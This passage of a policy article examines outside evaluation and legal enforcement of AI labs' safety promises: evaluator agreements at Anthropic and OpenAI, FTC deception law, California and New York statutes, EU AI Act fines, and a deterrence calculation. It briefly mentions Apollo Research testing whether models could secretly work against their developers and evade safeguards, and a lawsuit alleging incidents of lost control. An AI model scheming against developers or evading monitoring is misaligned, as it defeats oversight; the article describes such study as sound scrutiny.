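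This work began before the September pledge and is separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is still the closest thing so far to a test of how Anthropic treats an outside report. Anthropic allowed a finding that was awkward given its chief executive's public call for a slower pace, but it removed enough information that METR couldn't give its more detailed estimates. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up too.

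That defense is reasonable, but a company hiding something else would give the same one, and readers can tell the difference only by trusting METR to complain. The finding may also have been less unwelcome than it looks, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding that would put investors off will be a better test.

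### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The work is varied:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
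- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it discovers.

The terms are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the teams and can choose which staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

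Apollo got some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report any refusal to confirm.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes these terms and calls the assessors credible, noting that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. He also argues that the agreements plainly fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised, and worries that OpenAI now cites the weaker accord instead of that pledge. I'd put it slightly differently

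 from a simple broken promise: OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still deliver the access later, and Altman's pledge had no deadline.

Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe the two may say less to an assessor, especially if OpenAI chose them for the interview.

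### When a broken promise becomes deception

None of these arrangements includes a fine, but a company that makes a public promise may expose itself to action under general consumer protection law. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC counts a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC can act against a misleading statement even if no law required the company to make it.

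The FTC usually penalizes companies in two stages. For a first offense, it typically gets an order telling the company to stop, often with years of outside checks. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines of more than $50,000 for each violation. For example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and imposed an order in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

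Ferguson is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, which could reveal more about their safety work than any voluntary report. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the government's new AI task force, which is considering how existing liability laws might apply. It is hard to predict how far he will go, because the administration he serves negotiated the accord and praises self-policing.

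Deception law is easier to enforce against specific promises than vague ones. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, when the auditor had looked at only one model, the FTC would have a fairly clear case. It would have a weaker case against a company that had promised to develop AI "responsibly", because it is unclear exactly what would break that promise. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep a company's promises vague. It is also designed to protect consumers, but many people whom a dangerous model might hurt have never used the company's products or read its claims.

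State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He described the July attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force OpenAI to produce evidence about them.

### State laws on AI safety

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making voluntary safety frameworks enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company ignores its framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false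 or misleading statement about how it manages these risks.

Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework and can change it, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law doesn't stop a company from making such a change openly, but it can punish one that leaves a promise in its framework and secretly ignores it.

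SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach in some other way. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. These protections don't cover outside evaluators, and the OpenAI dispute suggests this could be a significant gap.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't file the required reports or makes false statements. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

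Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, which neither California's nor New York's law does. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring note that this resembles the accord's call for an independent auditor. The accord doesn't require signatories to choose auditors that have been through California's process, but doing so would in effect answer part of Desai's objection. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management and independent evaluation nationally.

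### The European Union's code and its fines

The optional EU code of practice has the largest penalties behind it because they come from the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but a year later signed the White House accord, which has no penalties.

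Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties under the Act, withhold information it has demanded or refuse it access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the code is not itself grounds for a fine, but the Commission takes a company's commitments under the code into account. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which might cost the company more than the fine.

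The code's safety chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for qualified ones and found none. The code covers more risks than the state laws in California and New York, according to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues. It fully includes misuse, unintended behavior and information security, and partly includes social effects such as addiction or self-harm. The state laws fully include only information security and leave out social effects.

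### Whether the fines are large enough

The company in the earlier example could gain $100 million by skipping its promised tests. It has a 20% chance of getting caught and expects to lose $50 million through damage to its reputation. Suppose its annual turnover is $50 billion.

A $1 million fine in California would add only $200,000 (20% of $1 million) to the company's expected loss, so the company would still save money by skipping the tests. The largest possible European fine, $1.5 billion, would add $300 million, which would be enough to make the company run them. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine one-tenth that size, its total expected loss would be $80 million, and it would skip the tests.

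The state fines are too small to change a large company's behavior by themselves. The lawsuits matter more than the money, because a court case can publicly establish that a company broke its word, and customers and investors may then punish it more heavily than the state could. The European fines could be enough if companies believe the Commission will impose them. The Commission has had that power for only a few months, and companies will learn more from its first serious case than from the text of the Act.

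The table sets out the main arrangements as they stood in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who pays | What is published | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | The accord doesn't say | Nothing is required | No penalty |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR and Accenture | Donors fund METR; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR's own assessments, with limited cuts | Bad publicity |
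| Assessors at OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | METR takes no payment | Reports, with cuts for confidential information | Bad publicity |
| FTC Act | The FTC | Taxpayers | Complaints and orders | An order, then fines if the company breaks it |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Taxpayers | The company's framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Up to $1 million per violation |
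| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The state attorney general and a new state office | Mostly the state and the developers it oversees | The company's safety plans | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission, with outside evaluators for some models | Taxpayers for the Commission; companies for their own evaluations | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
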